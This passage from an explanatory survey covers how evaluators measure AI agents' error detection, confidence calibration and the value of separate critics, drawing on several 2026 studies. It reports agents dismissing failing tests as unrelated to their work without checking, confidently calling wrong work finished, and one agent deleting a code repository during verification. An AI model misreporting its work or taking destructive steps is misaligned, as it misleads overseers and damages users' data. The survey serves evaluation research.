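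| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 40.6% | 77.2% | 36.5 | 19.7 | 16.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.0% | 26.6% | 14.6 | 14.5 | 0.1 |

The remainder must come from wrong candidates that the first round did not flag but the agent later corrected, minus any correct candidates it spoiled. The first round left 256 errors unflagged among GPT-5.5's 1,000 candidates. For the totals to add up, the agent must have corrected about 100 of these later, or more if it also spoiled some correct candidates. DeepSeek-V4-Flash has the largest gain of the ten agents but the lowest error detection rate, at 48.9%, so judging self-monitoring by detection rate alone would rank it last.

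The arithmetic is approximate because initial accuracy covers only the candidates that the team could replay, while final accuracy covers every run. The difference is only five of 267 runs for GPT-5.5, which hardly matters, but it is 34 runs for Qwen3.5-9B. Many of those 34 never produced a complete candidate and presumably failed. Qwen3.5-9B's candidates may therefore have gained more than 14.6 points, and the near-perfect match in the last row is partly coincidence.

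Splitting the final score this way helps show where an improvement comes from. Luo and colleagues let three small models produce a candidate, handed the run to a stronger model that checked and repaired it, and trained the small models on the successful continuations. Success rates rose by 12.7 points on average. Better first candidates accounted for 5.5 points, and larger gains after the first candidate accounted for the other 7.2. The success rate alone would not have shown that about two-fifths of the improvement came before any checking, even though the small models were trained only on what followed the candidate.

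### What the first round of checking leaves out

The table has remainders because Luo and colleagues score only the first round of checking on the first candidate. If an agent first checks only that the output file exists, gets a pass, and then runs a thorough test that finds the error, the metric still records a missed error. The judges' instructions count any successful check as a pass, however narrow it is, so the agents' low pass reliability partly reflects how often they begin with an easy check.

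The detection rate can also overstate how many errors an agent notices. Under the instructions, an error counts as exposed if it is visible in the output of a check, even if the agent at first fails to notice it. Suppose the librarian's coder had tested a child's loan and the program had printed a fine of 30 cents. A judge model with information about the exemption would label this a detected error. If the coder took the 30 cents for the right answer and stopped, the run would lower the repair rate but still count as a detection, although the coder had noticed nothing wrong. The rate also counts a detection when the agent flags a fault other than the one that makes the candidate wrong, such as a misspelled heading in a report whose totals are wrong.

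The scores also depend on when an agent first produces a complete answer. One programmer might write a whole program before running it, while another tests each part along the way. The second programmer's first complete version will be better, and its remaining errors will be ones the earlier tests could not find, so that programmer's detection rate will tend to be lower even if both are equally skilled at testing. An agent could even raise its detection rate by writing careless first drafts with obvious faults. Luo and colleagues report initial and final accuracy next to the detection rate, which makes such a change visible.

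### The last check before delivery

A user normally sees the last version of the work and hears about the last check, so it matters how reliable a pass is at that point. Two studies of programming agents measure this. *FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had ten agents build software features in two to ten stages, each extending the agent's earlier code. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) gave ten agents 280 chains of 20 successive requests, also building on the agent's own code. Both studies graded every stage or request with hidden tests and did not tell the agents the results. The table compares their findings with the first-round figures.

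| Which check | Share of all work that is right | Right after a pass | Right without a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| First round on the first candidate (Luo and colleagues) | 32% | 51.5% | about 7% (flagged) |
| Last self-test of a stage (Wang and colleagues) | 50.4% | 52.7% | 45.2% (self-test failed) |
| Own tests before submission (Cuadron and Gupta) | 91.4% | 91.7% | about 91% (no passing run) |

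The first two rows have nearly the same pass reliability, but a pass is much more informative in the first. In the first round, a pass raises the chance that the work is right from 32% to over 51%. By the last self-test, a pass raises that chance by only two percentage points. In the third row, pass reliability is over 90%, but a pass adds almost no information because nearly all the work is right anyway. (The last figure in that row is an estimate from two others in the paper, the 8.3% failure rate after a passing run and the 59% of failures that follow one.) Pass reliability is hard to interpret unless the evaluator also reports how often the work is right overall.

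Even a competent agent's checks can be expected to become somewhat less useful between the first and the last. By the end, the agent has fixed the errors its tests could find, so the remaining errors are mostly ones they can't. But these errors often violate requirements the agent had been given. Wang and colleagues examined 60 stages in which the agent's tests appeared to cover every requirement and passed, while the hidden tests failed. In 34 of them, the specifications explicitly stated the violated requirement. An agent that misreads a requirement can write a test that repeats the mistake, which the faulty program will then pass.

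Agents also don't always act on a failed check. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, 367 stages ended with a failing self-test, and in 321 of them the agent said the failure was unrelated to its work or predated it. It had verified this on the original code in only 23 of these cases. Some of the claims may well have been correct, because 45% of the stages that ended with a failing self-test passed the hidden tests.

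In 94.9% of the stages that followed a failed one, the agent never noticed the earlier error. Agents noticed the error in 50 stages and repaired it in 34 of them. This 68% repair rate is well above the average in Luo and colleagues' study, but because the agents noticed so few errors, they repaired only about 3.5% of them overall. Reporting the repair rate without the detection rate would make these agents look much better at correcting their errors than they are. The missed errors also harmed later work. Agents implemented the next stage's new behavior correctly 70.2% of the time after a stage that had passed, but only 22.6% of the time after one that had failed. Task difficulty explains only a small part of this gap, because a large gap remained when Wang and colleagues compared agents on the same stage of the same task.

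### Repair when someone else finds the error

An agent may leave an error unrepaired because it can't fix it or because it doesn't know about it. To separate these causes, Cuadron and Gupta waited until an agent had submitted wrong work as finished, then told it only that verification had failed and gave it one round to repair the work. Five models repaired between 29% and 45% of the errors, although the paper's introduction gives a lower range, from a tenth to a third. The agents' own checks had missed these errors, so they are probably harder than the average error in Luo and colleagues' repair rate. At least for these errors, agents often failed to make a correction because they hadn't noticed the error.

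For GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3, repeating the same message after every failed attempt slowly raised the share of repaired errors, from about 30% to between 54% and 59% after eight rounds. Telling the agent once which tests had failed worked as well as about three rounds of the bare message. A repair rate therefore depends heavily on how much the agent learns about the error. Luo and colleagues' agents usually had an error message or a wrong output to work from, so their average of 49.4% is hard to compare with results from experiments where the agent learns only that something is wrong.

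Successful repairs also helped with later work. After the agent repaired an error, the next request failed 3% to 12% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 23% to 31% when the error remained. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the errors that agents repair may be the less serious ones.

Cuadron and Gupta also measured the effect of false alarms by telling two of the agents that correct work had failed. About 98% of these needless repair rounds left the work correct. Programming agents with tools are thus much less likely to spoil correct work than the models of 2023, which were only asked to reconsider. When the agents got a message and a repair round after all requests that had actually failed, they completed more chains, but the share of chains in which a previously passing test broke rose by 3 to 9 percentage points. A repair rate that covers only the current request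 would count a repair as a success even if it broke an earlier request.

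## Does a system's confidence show when it is wrong?

A check that only passes or flags a program doesn't distinguish work that is almost certainly right from work that is only probably right. Evaluators can get a finer answer by asking the agent for the probability that its work is correct. If the librarian's team reported 97%, she might accept the program as it is. At 80% she might ask for another check, and at 30% she might hand the job to a human programmer. Her decisions would depend on whether the numbers are accurate on average and whether they are higher for right programs than for wrong ones, and an agent can have either property without the other.

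### Three scores for a stated probability

Suppose an evaluator collects *N* results, each with a confidence *c* between 0 and 1 and an outcome *y*, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. To compute the calibration error, the evaluator sorts the results into bins by confidence (usually ten) and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of successes there:

calibration error = sum over bins of (results in bin ÷ *N*) × |share of successes − average confidence|

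A low calibration error lets a user apply a fixed rule for accepting an agent's work. If a wrong program would cost the librarian ten times as much as a check, she should skip the check only when the chance of success is above 90%. This rule fails if the agent succeeds on only 60% of the tasks where it reports 95%.

Discrimination is the ability to give right work higher confidence than wrong work. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher confidence (*c*⁺) than a randomly chosen failure (*c*⁻). *Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026) gives the version that counts ties as half:

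AUROC = P(*c*⁺ > *c*⁻) + ½ P(*c*⁺ = *c*⁻)

An AUROC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance. AUROC matters to someone who has time to recheck only some results and wants to start with the most likely failures.

The Brier score is the average squared distance between confidence and outcome, so lower is better:

Brier score = (1/*N*) × sum of (*c* − *y*)²

Poor calibration and poor discrimination both worsen a system's Brier score. The score is useful for choosing which agent's confidence to use in deciding when a person should take over, especially if the cost of a mistake varies from task to task.

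The table compares two agents that each succeed on 70% of their tasks.

| | Always reports 70% | Reports 90% on every success, 50% on every failure |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration error | 0 | 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.22 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |
| Brier score | 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21 | 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.5² = 0.082 |

Calibration error and AUROC rank the agents in opposite orders. The 90/50 agent is far more useful, because anyone who knows its pattern can accept every result it rates at 90% and send back every result it rates at 50%. An evaluator could also fix its calibration by replacing 90% with 100% and 50% with 0%. Replacing numbers this way would not help the constant agent, because it gives every task the same one.

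The Brier score and AUROC can rank systems differently. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) describes a participant who reports 100% on every right answer and 99% on every wrong one. Discrimination is perfect, but at a success rate of 70% the Brier score would be 0.29, worse than the constant agent's 0.21.

Lin and colleagues found a real case of good calibration without discrimination. They had Llama-3.1-8B attempt simulated household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based benchmark, and at every step estimate its chance of success. The AUROC was 0.293, so confidence tended to be higher on the runs that failed. They then recalibrated these estimates with a mapping that could shift them but not reverse their order. This brought the calibration error below 0.001, the lowest of the four methods compared, but only by making the confidence almost constant,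 which left the AUROC at 0.498, close to the 0.5 expected by chance.

### Sensitivity and the readiness to answer "wrong"

A checker that answers only "right" or "wrong" raises a similar problem. It can reach an error detection rate of 100% by flagging everything. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception, separates the ability to tell right from wrong from the readiness to answer "wrong". It assumes that each piece of work produces an impression of quality in the checker, which is higher on average for right work but varies along a bell curve. The checker passes whatever lies above a threshold. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. The criterion describes where the threshold lies:

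d′ = z(share of right work passed) − z(share of wrong work passed)

criterion = −½ × [z(share of right work passed) + z(share of wrong work passed)]

Here z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. A d′ of 0 means the checker can't tell right from wrong, and a negative criterion means it is biased towards passing.

*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, April 2026) applied these measures to self-correction. Gemma 3 27B answered 7,227 trivia questions and stated its confidence in each answer. The researchers then showed it each question with its own answer, asked whether the answer was correct, and asked for the answer it believed was correct. They turned off random sampling so that a better second answer could not come from chance variation. The model had no tools.

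Gemma approved 98% of its right answers, but also 68% of its wrong ones. Its sensitivity (d′) was 1.67 and its criterion was −1.34, which indicates a strong bias towards approval. The smaller Qwen 2.5 7B had a similar d′ of 1.63. With the same sensitivity and a neutral criterion, Gemma would have flagged about 80% of its wrong answers instead of 32%, and about 20% of its right ones instead of 2%. A model's error detection rate can therefore more than double without the model getting any better at recognizing errors.

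However, d′ depends on how easy the errors are to spot. When the team showed Gemma wrong answers written by another model, d′ was 2.57 for plausible answers and 5.08 for answers from an unrelated field. Luo and colleagues' figures for first-round checks imply a d′ of about 1.4 for GPT-5.5 and 2.0 for the much weaker Qwen3.5-9B. Qwen's higher detection rate therefore reflects more than a greater readiness to flag errors, but the mistakes it checked may have been easier to spot.

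AUROC also depends on how good a model is at the task, not just on its self-knowledge. Servajean and Servajean point out that a better model has more information for judging its own answers, so its confidence tends to separate right answers from wrong ones better. They recommend meta-d′, the d′ that an ideal observer would need on the task to produce the observed confidence ratings. Dividing meta-d′ by the model's actual d′ shows how much of the available information the confidence ratings reflect. On this ratio, GPT-5 and two other models scored between 0.5 and 1 on three tasks, such as deciding whether someone had deleted a "the" from a sentence. In *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026), a related measure predicted how much accuracy models gained by answering only the half of the questions on which they were most confident (the rank correlation was 0.80). But meta-d′ is designed for choices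 between two options, not for tasks such as writing a program.

### Knowing that an answer is wrong, and being able to fix it

Self-correction raised Gemma's accuracy from 75.5% to 79.2%. Kumaran and colleagues also asked what predicted a revision and what predicted its success. The table's first column gives the AUROCs for revision across the 1,764 wrong answers, and the second gives the AUROCs for success across the 856 of those that the model revised.

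| Predictor | Whether the model revised | Whether the revision was right |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.657 | 0.524 |
| Strength of the model's verdict on its answer | 0.907 | 0.531 |
| Internal signal | 0.921 | 0.614 |

The model's stated confidence somewhat predicted whether it would revise a wrong answer, but hardly predicted whether the new answer would be right. About a third of the revisions succeeded, whether or not the model had first flagged the error. Low confidence might therefore justify another check, but the librarian couldn't use it to decide whether to call a programmer or let the model try again.

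The internal signal comes from a simple classifier that the team trained on the model's internal activity at the line break after its answer, before the model received the request to verify. The signal carried some information about which errors the model could fix, and the result held for Qwen 2.5 7B (0.679). But an AUROC of 0.614 is a weak basis for a decision, and users of most commercial models have no access to internal activity.

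### Better calibration in recent models

Rabanser and colleagues asked each agent to rate its confidence after it finished a task. Calibration was noticeably better in recent models, particularly Claude models. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. The project's results site, Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Key Findings*, describes discrimination as stagnating, which fits GAIA better than τ-bench.

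Better calibration does not necessarily mean better self-knowledge, because an overconfident agent's calibration also improves when its success rate rises towards its usual confidence. In the Princeton results, the predictability score (1 minus the Brier score) rose from 0.43 for Claude 3 Haiku to 0.82 for GPT-5.5. An agent that reported 90% confidence on every task would score 0.32 at Claude 3 Haiku's success rate and 0.76 at GPT-5.5's, a slightly larger rise. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that developers have deliberately trained for calibration. That may be true, but the rise in predictability is not enough to show it. Most of the gain in overall reliability came from predictability, so higher success rates may also explain much of the reliability gain.

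Grading mistakes distort measured calibration too. An agent that confidently solves a task looks overconfident if its solution is marked wrong because of a faulty answer key. When the Princeton team excluded the airline tasks with known errors, predictability rose for almost every agent, and calibration improved most clearly.

Calibration can also improve because an overconfident agent lowers all its estimates. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, gave three models 100 difficult programming tasks. A fresh copy of the same model then read the code and estimated the chance that it was correct. The average estimate was 73% for GPT-5.2-Codex, which had succeeded on 35% of the tasks, and 77% for Gemini 3 Pro, which had succeeded on 22%. Telling the reviewing copy to look for bugs reduced GPT-5.2-Codex's calibration error from 0.42 to 0.30.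 But its estimates fell almost equally for right and wrong code, by 11 and 12 points, so discrimination did not improve. For Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, estimates fell more for wrong code than for right code, which would be better discrimination, but with 100 tasks the difference could be due to chance.

### Confidence during a long run

A confidence rating at the end of a task comes too late if the agent has already deleted a file or spent hours on a hopeless approach. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) notes that existing methods typically assess confidence only from the final action. An evaluator could ask for confidence at every step, but would then need to know whether each step was correct. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) argues that this is often ill-defined because a long task has many valid routes. He labels every step with the eventual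 outcome of the run, so a sensible first step counts as a failure if a later mistake makes the run fail.

With these labels, confidence can have a high AUROC because it tracks how easy the task is, the step's position in the run, or how well this attempt is going, since each can predict the outcome. Only the last helps a user decide whether to abandon an attempt and start again. Hathidara isolates it by comparing confidence at the same step in successful and failed attempts at the same task.

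The number of steps an agent has taken so far can predict failure better than the agent's own confidence. In ALFWorld, failing runs tend to continue until they reach the step limit, so a high step count is a bad sign. Lin and colleagues found that a forecast based only on the number of steps taken so far had an AUROC of 0.755 for Qwen3.5-9B, compared with 0.533 for the agent's confidence. On 300 questions that required looking up documents, the agent's confidence ranked runs slightly better than the step count did, but the difference could have been due to chance.

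A single calibration error computed over all steps can also hide large errors at individual steps. On those 300 questions, Qwen2.5-32B's average confidence was 17 points too low at the first step and 32 points too high at the sixth, but its calibration error over all steps was only 0.125. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered more questions correctly (72% against 66%) but had a higher calibration error of 0.248. This comparison makes Qwen2.5-32B look better calibrated than it was, because its early and late errors partly cancel, while Gemini 3.1 Pro was overconfident at every step.

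Hathidara trained a small agent to predict the outcome of its own runs in ALFWorld, a text-based environment. Its calibration error fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, depending on the training method, mostly because it learned that it usually fails. Discrimination between successful and failed runs in the first three steps also improved, from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. But the agent became no better at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. Its confidence could therefore help decide which tasks to hand to a person at the outset, but not when to restart an attempt. In TextWorld, another text-based environment, training did make the agent better at telling such attempts apart during the first few steps.

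Kaddour and colleagues had the reviewing copies estimate the chance of success partway through the programming runs. Claude Opus 4.5's estimates averaged 58% a quarter of the way through and 17% at three quarters, while the true success rate was 27%. Calibration error fell from 0.31 to 0.21, but AUROC also fell, from 0.62 to 0.52, because the estimates dropped more on runs that succeeded (46 points) than on runs that failed (38 points).

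Confidence at the end can be much more informative. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested five models on three sets of hard questions, most of which required long web searches. Confidence at the last step had an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through, neither confidence nor any of the measures based on word probabilities exceeded 0.60. Even at the end, the agents were badly overconfident, with a calibration error of 0.34. Like the 90/50 agent's, their numbers were poor as probabilities but useful for sorting.

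Li and colleagues attribute the late improvement to changes of direction. On BrowseComp, one of the three sets, agents abandoned their line of search an average of 8.5 times per run, and confidence in an abandoned line has little bearing on the final answer. Confidence was weakly related to correctness before the last change of direction and more strongly related afterwards. This fits their explanation, but steps after the last change also come later in the run, when the agent has more evidence.

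On TerminalBench, where agents change direction less often, confidence halfway through a run had an AUROC between 0.66 and 0.78 for three models. This is well above what Kaddour and colleagues found for most programming runs, possibly because the working agent reported its own confidence on TerminalBench, while Kaddour's team asked a separate copy of the agent. The TerminalBench tasks may also vary more in difficulty, which would raise AUROC even if the agents could not tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same task.

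On research questions, Li and colleagues got higher accuracy by letting an agent finish and restarting it if its final confidence was low than by making it reconsider whenever its confidence dropped during the run. This held for both models and all three question sets they tested, with a similar number of steps. But a web search leaves nothing to undo, while an agent that has changed a customer's booking can't simply start again, so a warning that comes only at the end is much less useful for tasks like that.

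## Does a separate checker improve the result?

An agent that misreads a request can be confident in work that fails, and the tests it writes may contain the same mistake. Developers therefore often add a separate critic to check the work. An evaluator can score a critic in isolation by giving it finished runs with known results and counting how often its verdict is right, but this score can be misleading.

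*VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) scored three checkers this way on agents that operate a computer through its screen. On ScienceBoard, a benchmark of tasks in scientific software, a model that judged each run from selected observations was right 71.6% of the time. But the paper's error rates imply that only about 24% of the runs succeeded, so a checker that rejected every run would have been right about 76% of the time. The paper's own checker, which also searches files and databases for evidence, was right 86.4% of the time.

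Even when a critic scores well in isolation, an evaluator can't tell from that score how much the critic adds, because the coder has usually checked its work already. Suppose the librarian's coder writes 100 programs, and 40 of the first drafts are wrong. The coder finds and fixes 20 of those itself. A critic that catches 60% of wrong first drafts would have caught 24 of the 40, but if the coder has already fixed 16 of those 24, the critic catches only 8 of the remaining 20. If the coder then repairs half of those 8, the success rate rises from 80% to 84%. If the critic's false alarms also lead the coder to spoil two good programs, the gain shrinks to two percentage points.

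The direct way to measure a critic's contribution is to run the same tasks with and without it:

value added = success rate with the critic − success rate without it

The difference in results with and without the critic combines the effects that matter to the user: which errors the critic finds, whether the coder can act on its reports, and how much correct work the revisions spoil. It applies only to that critic with that coder on those tasks. The evaluator should also report the ratio of the costs with and without the critic, since the money spent on a critic could instead buy a better coder or more attempts.

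### Seventeen ways to organize checking

In *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) made this comparison for 17 designs and seven coding models. They used 31 tasks from TerminalBench 2.1 and about 30 from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 reported problems in real software projects. Each model attempted each task three times per design, and automatic graders marked the results. Without any of the designs, the models solved an average of 55.1% of the TerminalBench tasks and 70.9% of the SWE-bench tasks.

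The table groups the designs by when the harness intervenes. Changes are in percentage points, averaged over the seven models, and costs are multiples of the cost without intervention.

| When the harness steps in | Designs | TerminalBench: change (cost) | SWE-bench Verified: change (cost) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start, with an instruction to check the work | 2 | +1.2 to +3.3 (1.03–1.08) | −1.1 to +3.9 (0.93–0.94) |
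| During the run, with reminders to check | 3 | +3.5 to +5.4 (0.90–1.12) | −0.3 to +3.6 (0.85–0.89) |
| When the agent tries to finish, with a request to recheck or a rejection | 8 | +0.7 to +6.0 (1.60–1.76 for rejections) | −0.5 to +6.2 (1.48–1.56 for rejections) |
| Before acceptance, with a review by a critic | 4 | +5.9 to +9.5 (1.13–1.25) | +3.9 to +6.6 (1.00–1.04) |

In the last group, the critic starts without the coder's conversation history. It receives the task and can test the coder's files but can't change them. It reports what it finds, and the coder revises the work. In one run, the coder, MiniMax-M2.5, had to write a search pattern for dates in a log file. It tested the pattern and reported that it was finished. The critic then tried a line in which the date came before the network address, and the pattern missed the date. The coder fixed the pattern and passed the grader, which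 it had failed without the critic.

A critic can help even if its overall verdicts are poor, because a single reproducible failure gives the coder something to fix. This may be why Zhang and colleagues' results look better than those of Cuadron and Gupta, who found that models reviewing a finished implementation barely beat chance.

Some of the gain from review might come from giving the coder another turn. The designs that intervene when the agent tries to finish help separate the two effects, because they reopen the work without any outside findings. On TerminalBench, the best of them added 6.0 points and the best review design added 9.5. On SWE-bench Verified, the figures were 6.2 and 6.6, so telling the coder that its work was not finished improved accuracy almost as much as a critic did. However, it cost about 50% more than the plain run, while review cost almost nothing extra, partly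 because the critic, Qwen3.7-Plus, costs less per token than six of the seven coders.

Zhang and colleagues also set 18 visual tasks, such as building a playable game or a configurable 3D lamp. No program can grade these well, so human raters compared two results for the same task, one made with a checking design and one without, and did not know which was which. Designs with a critic won more comparisons than they lost, by 13.2 to 23.8 percentage points. For the one design tested from each of the other groups, the difference was between −3.2 and +2.7 points.

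### Which design is best depends on the benchmark

The four review designs differ in whether the critic sees the trace of the run as well as the coder's file changes, and in whether it works from the coder's assumptions and claims as well as the task's requirements.

| What the critic sees | What guides its checks | TerminalBench | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes | Task and coder's claims | +5.9 | +5.1 |
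| Changes | Task alone | +6.9 | +6.6 |
| Changes and trace | Task and coder's claims | +8.4 | +6.1 |
| Changes and trace | Task alone | +9.5 | +3.9 |

The design in the last row ranked first of all 17 on TerminalBench but last of the four review designs on SWE-bench Verified. A developer who picked a design from the TerminalBench results alone would have chosen the most expensive kind of review and got the smallest benefit on SWE-bench. On the visual tasks, critics that saw only the changes did better than critics that also saw the trace.

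The ranking in the TerminalBench column is uncertain. Zhang and colleagues list a starting accuracy of 56.8% for the design in the first row and 55.1% for all the others. If the first design's gain were also measured from 55.1%, it would be 7.6 points, and that design would move from fourth place to third.

The averages also hide large differences between models. Automatically asking the model to run and check the program raised Qwen3.8-Max's accuracy on TerminalBench by 12.0 points but lowered DeepSeek V4-Flash's by 10.7. One design that rejects the finished work lowered GLM-5.2's accuracy by 1.2 points on TerminalBench and raised it by 13.8 on SWE-bench. Reviews by a critic had more consistent effects, lowering accuracy in only 5 of 56 combinations of model, design and benchmark. Still, much of their average gain on SWE-bench came from Kimi-K2.7-Code, which improved by 13.8 to 20.7 points.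 Without that model, the average gains would be 1.9 to 4.8 points instead of 3.9 to 6.6.

Some of this variation is probably due to chance. A model's TerminalBench score is based on at most 93 runs, three for each of 31 tasks. If all the tasks were equally hard, chance would typically change the difference between two such scores by about 7 points, and the average difference over seven models by nearly 3. The actual effects should be somewhat smaller, because the scores being compared come from the same tasks, and a model solves some tasks either every time or never. But the best and worst review designs are only 3.6 points apart on TerminalBench and 2.7 on SWE-bench, so the reversal in their order could well be due to chance. The finding that review helps on average is much better supported, since all four designs improved the average on both benchmarks and on the visual tasks.

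A model's results for different designs share a baseline, so if the model happened to do badly in its baseline runs, every design would appear to help it. All 17 designs raised MiniMax-M2.5's accuracy on SWE-bench, and all 17 raised the accuracy of both Qwen coders on TerminalBench. These models may benefit from any kind of checking, or their baseline scores may have been unusually low. Extra baseline runs would settle this with fewer runs than repeating every design.

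The choice of tasks also affects the size of the gains. Zhang and colleagues chose the TerminalBench tasks partly by how often four of the models had solved them in a pilot, to balance easy, intermediate and hard ones. For SWE-bench, they adjusted the selection after seeing baseline results so that it included tasks with room for improvement. A checker can improve results more on such tasks than on ones that models nearly always solve, so the gains on the full benchmarks could be smaller. And if the runs used to pick the tasks also served as the baseline, some tasks would have been picked because models failed them by chance, and models would tend to do better on a second attempt at those even without a checker.

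Finally, one critic model wrote all the reviews. Two of the coders belong to the same family as the critic, and on TerminalBench they were among the models that gained most from review. This seems to count against the worry that related models share blind spots, but the same two coders also gained a lot from designs with no critic. A stronger critic, or one from another family, might give quite different results.

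### When more checking lowers the success rate

More review helped on average in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. With one critic, the average score on TerminalBench was 62.7% with one round of review, 65.6% with two, and 66.1% with four. Four critics working in parallel brought the average to 65.8% at a lower total cost than four rounds, because the coder revised its work once instead of after every round. But over half of the average gain from the second round came from Qwen3.7-Max, which rose from 59.5% to 70.2%, while Kimi-K2.7-Code fell from 60.7% to 58.3%.

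Checking can do harm because it sometimes changes the work being checked. When Zhang and colleagues told Qwen3.7-Max at the start to verify its work, it deleted a code repository to prepare for another test, could not fully restore it, and failed a task that it had passed without the instruction. When asked to recheck its work on the same task, Kimi left its test files in the branches that the grader inspected.

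Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-VERIFIER*, varied the amount of checking directly. Their checker works before the agent acts. It scores the next command that the agent proposes, and if the score is below a threshold, the agent proposes alternatives and the checker picks one. Raising the threshold makes the checker step in more often. With MiniMax-M2.7 as the agent, on 202 SWE-bench tasks with variable outcomes, one version of the checker gave these results:

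| Share of steps with a comparison of alternatives | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None | 68.48% |
| 0.47% | 72.28% |
| 100% | 67.16% |

Having the checker compare alternatives at every step did slightly worse than not checking. Zou and colleagues suggest that the checker had learned to recognize steps that need checking, but not to choose well between similar commands. They had trained it on varied commands from several models, but in use the alternatives all come from the same agent and may differ only slightly. If most of the agent's first choices are sound, a checker that can't tell the alternatives apart will replace some good commands with worse ones.

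The evidence for a drop below the unchecked level is weak, because the unchecked score varied by about 3.5 points between runs. The 72.28% is also the best result from five thresholds, and choosing the best of several noisy results tends to overstate the success rate. On all 500 tasks, the same version raised the success rate only from 75.47% to 76.93%. A separate test on all 500 tasks also found no benefit from constant checking. When the agent itself compared three alternatives at every step, it solved 75.27% of the tasks at 3.35 times the cost.

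Whether extra checking helps depends heavily on the checker's skill. In *Mid-Harness*, Kang, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026) had a small model propose eight commands at every step and changed only the model that chose among them. The small model solved 50.00% of the tasks without a choice of commands and 51.02% when it chose from the eight itself. When the much stronger GPT-5.6 Sol chose, the success rate was 68.03%, 17 points higher than when the small model chose.

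Kang and colleagues also let models choose among three of their own finished runs. The possible gain has a ceiling here, because a perfect chooser would succeed whenever at least one of the three runs did, which is pass@3. An evaluator can therefore compute how much of the available gain the checker captured:

share of gain captured = (success rate after choosing − average success rate of a run) ÷ (pass@3 − average success rate of a run)

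For the 9-billion-parameter model, this is (55.10 − 50.00) ÷ (69.39 − 50.00), or about 26%. For the 4-billion-parameter model it is negative, because choosing lowered its success rate from 38.78% to 34.69%, which is worse than picking a run at random. That drop amounts to about four tasks, so it may be chance, but with pass@3 at 57.14%, the small model clearly gained little of the 18 points available.

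### Two checks that miss the same errors

If two checks each miss 20% of errors, a developer might expect both to miss only 4%. That is correct if their misses are independent. To see what happens otherwise, let *M*₁ be 1 when the first check misses an error and 0 when it catches it, and define *M*₂ the same way for the second check. If the miss rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂, the covariance of *M*₁ and *M*₂ is the probability that both miss minus *p*₁*p*₂. The correlation ρ is this covariance divided by the two standard deviations, which are √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) and √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)). Rearranging gives

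P(both miss) = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

This is the formula for two dependent steps in a pipeline, applied to misses instead of successes. With *p*₁ = *p*₂ = 0.2 and ρ = 0.5, it gives 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.12. The two checks would handle 100 errors as follows:

| | Independent misses | Correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Both catch the error | 64 | 72 |
| Only the first catches it | 16 | 8 |
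| Only the second catches it | 16 | 8 |
| Both miss it | 4 | 12 |

In both columns, each check catches 80 of the 100 errors. Of the 20 errors that the first check misses, the second catches 16 if the checks are independent but only 8 if they are correlated.

Evaluators can measure how much two checkers' errors overlap with the correlation ρ, which statisticians call phi when both variables are yes-or-no. It is 0 when the checkers share only as many errors as chance would produce. Evaluators can't use the agreement rate instead, because accurate checkers agree often even when their errors are unrelated. Two checkers that are each right 90% of the time agree on at least 80% of cases, and on 82% if their errors are independent.

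Phi can reach 1 only if both checkers have the same error rate. With error rates of 10% and 5%, it can't exceed about 0.69, even if the worse checker makes every error the better one makes. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) therefore also divide phi by the largest value the two error rates allow.

For multiple-choice questions, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) instead measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. With four options, two models picking wrong answers at random would agree one third of the time. The paper finds more agreement between models from the same developer or with the same base architecture, and between more accurate models. Some of this agreement may arise because certain wrong answers are more plausible than others, rather than from a flaw the models share.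 Still, a developer who replaces two weak checkers with two strong ones may find that their remaining errors overlap more.

Overlap can make a large panel of checkers worth little more than a small one. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine judge models on about 1,000 items and found an average phi of 0.391. If *k* judges all have pairwise correlation φ, the number of independent judges that would carry the same information is

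effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

which gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18. By this formula, no number of extra judges with the same correlation could raise the total above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 items, when independent errors would have led to fewer than one such case.

Correlations between pairs of checkers don't determine how often a whole panel fails together. Suppose three checkers each miss half of all errors, and any two of them miss independently. All three could miss together a quarter of the time or never, depending on how the third relates to the other two combined. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) recommends measuring the joint failure rate directly, because it limits the accuracy achievable by voting or by sending each question to the most suitable model. On a set of mathematics problems, 17 models were all wrong 5.2% of the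 time, so no way of choosing among their answers could exceed 94.8% accuracy. This joint failure rate was about two and a half times what a statistical model fitted to their pairwise correlations predicted. On a set of graduate science questions, 52 models were never all wrong on the 130 questions that every model had answered.

### Does a checker from another family help?

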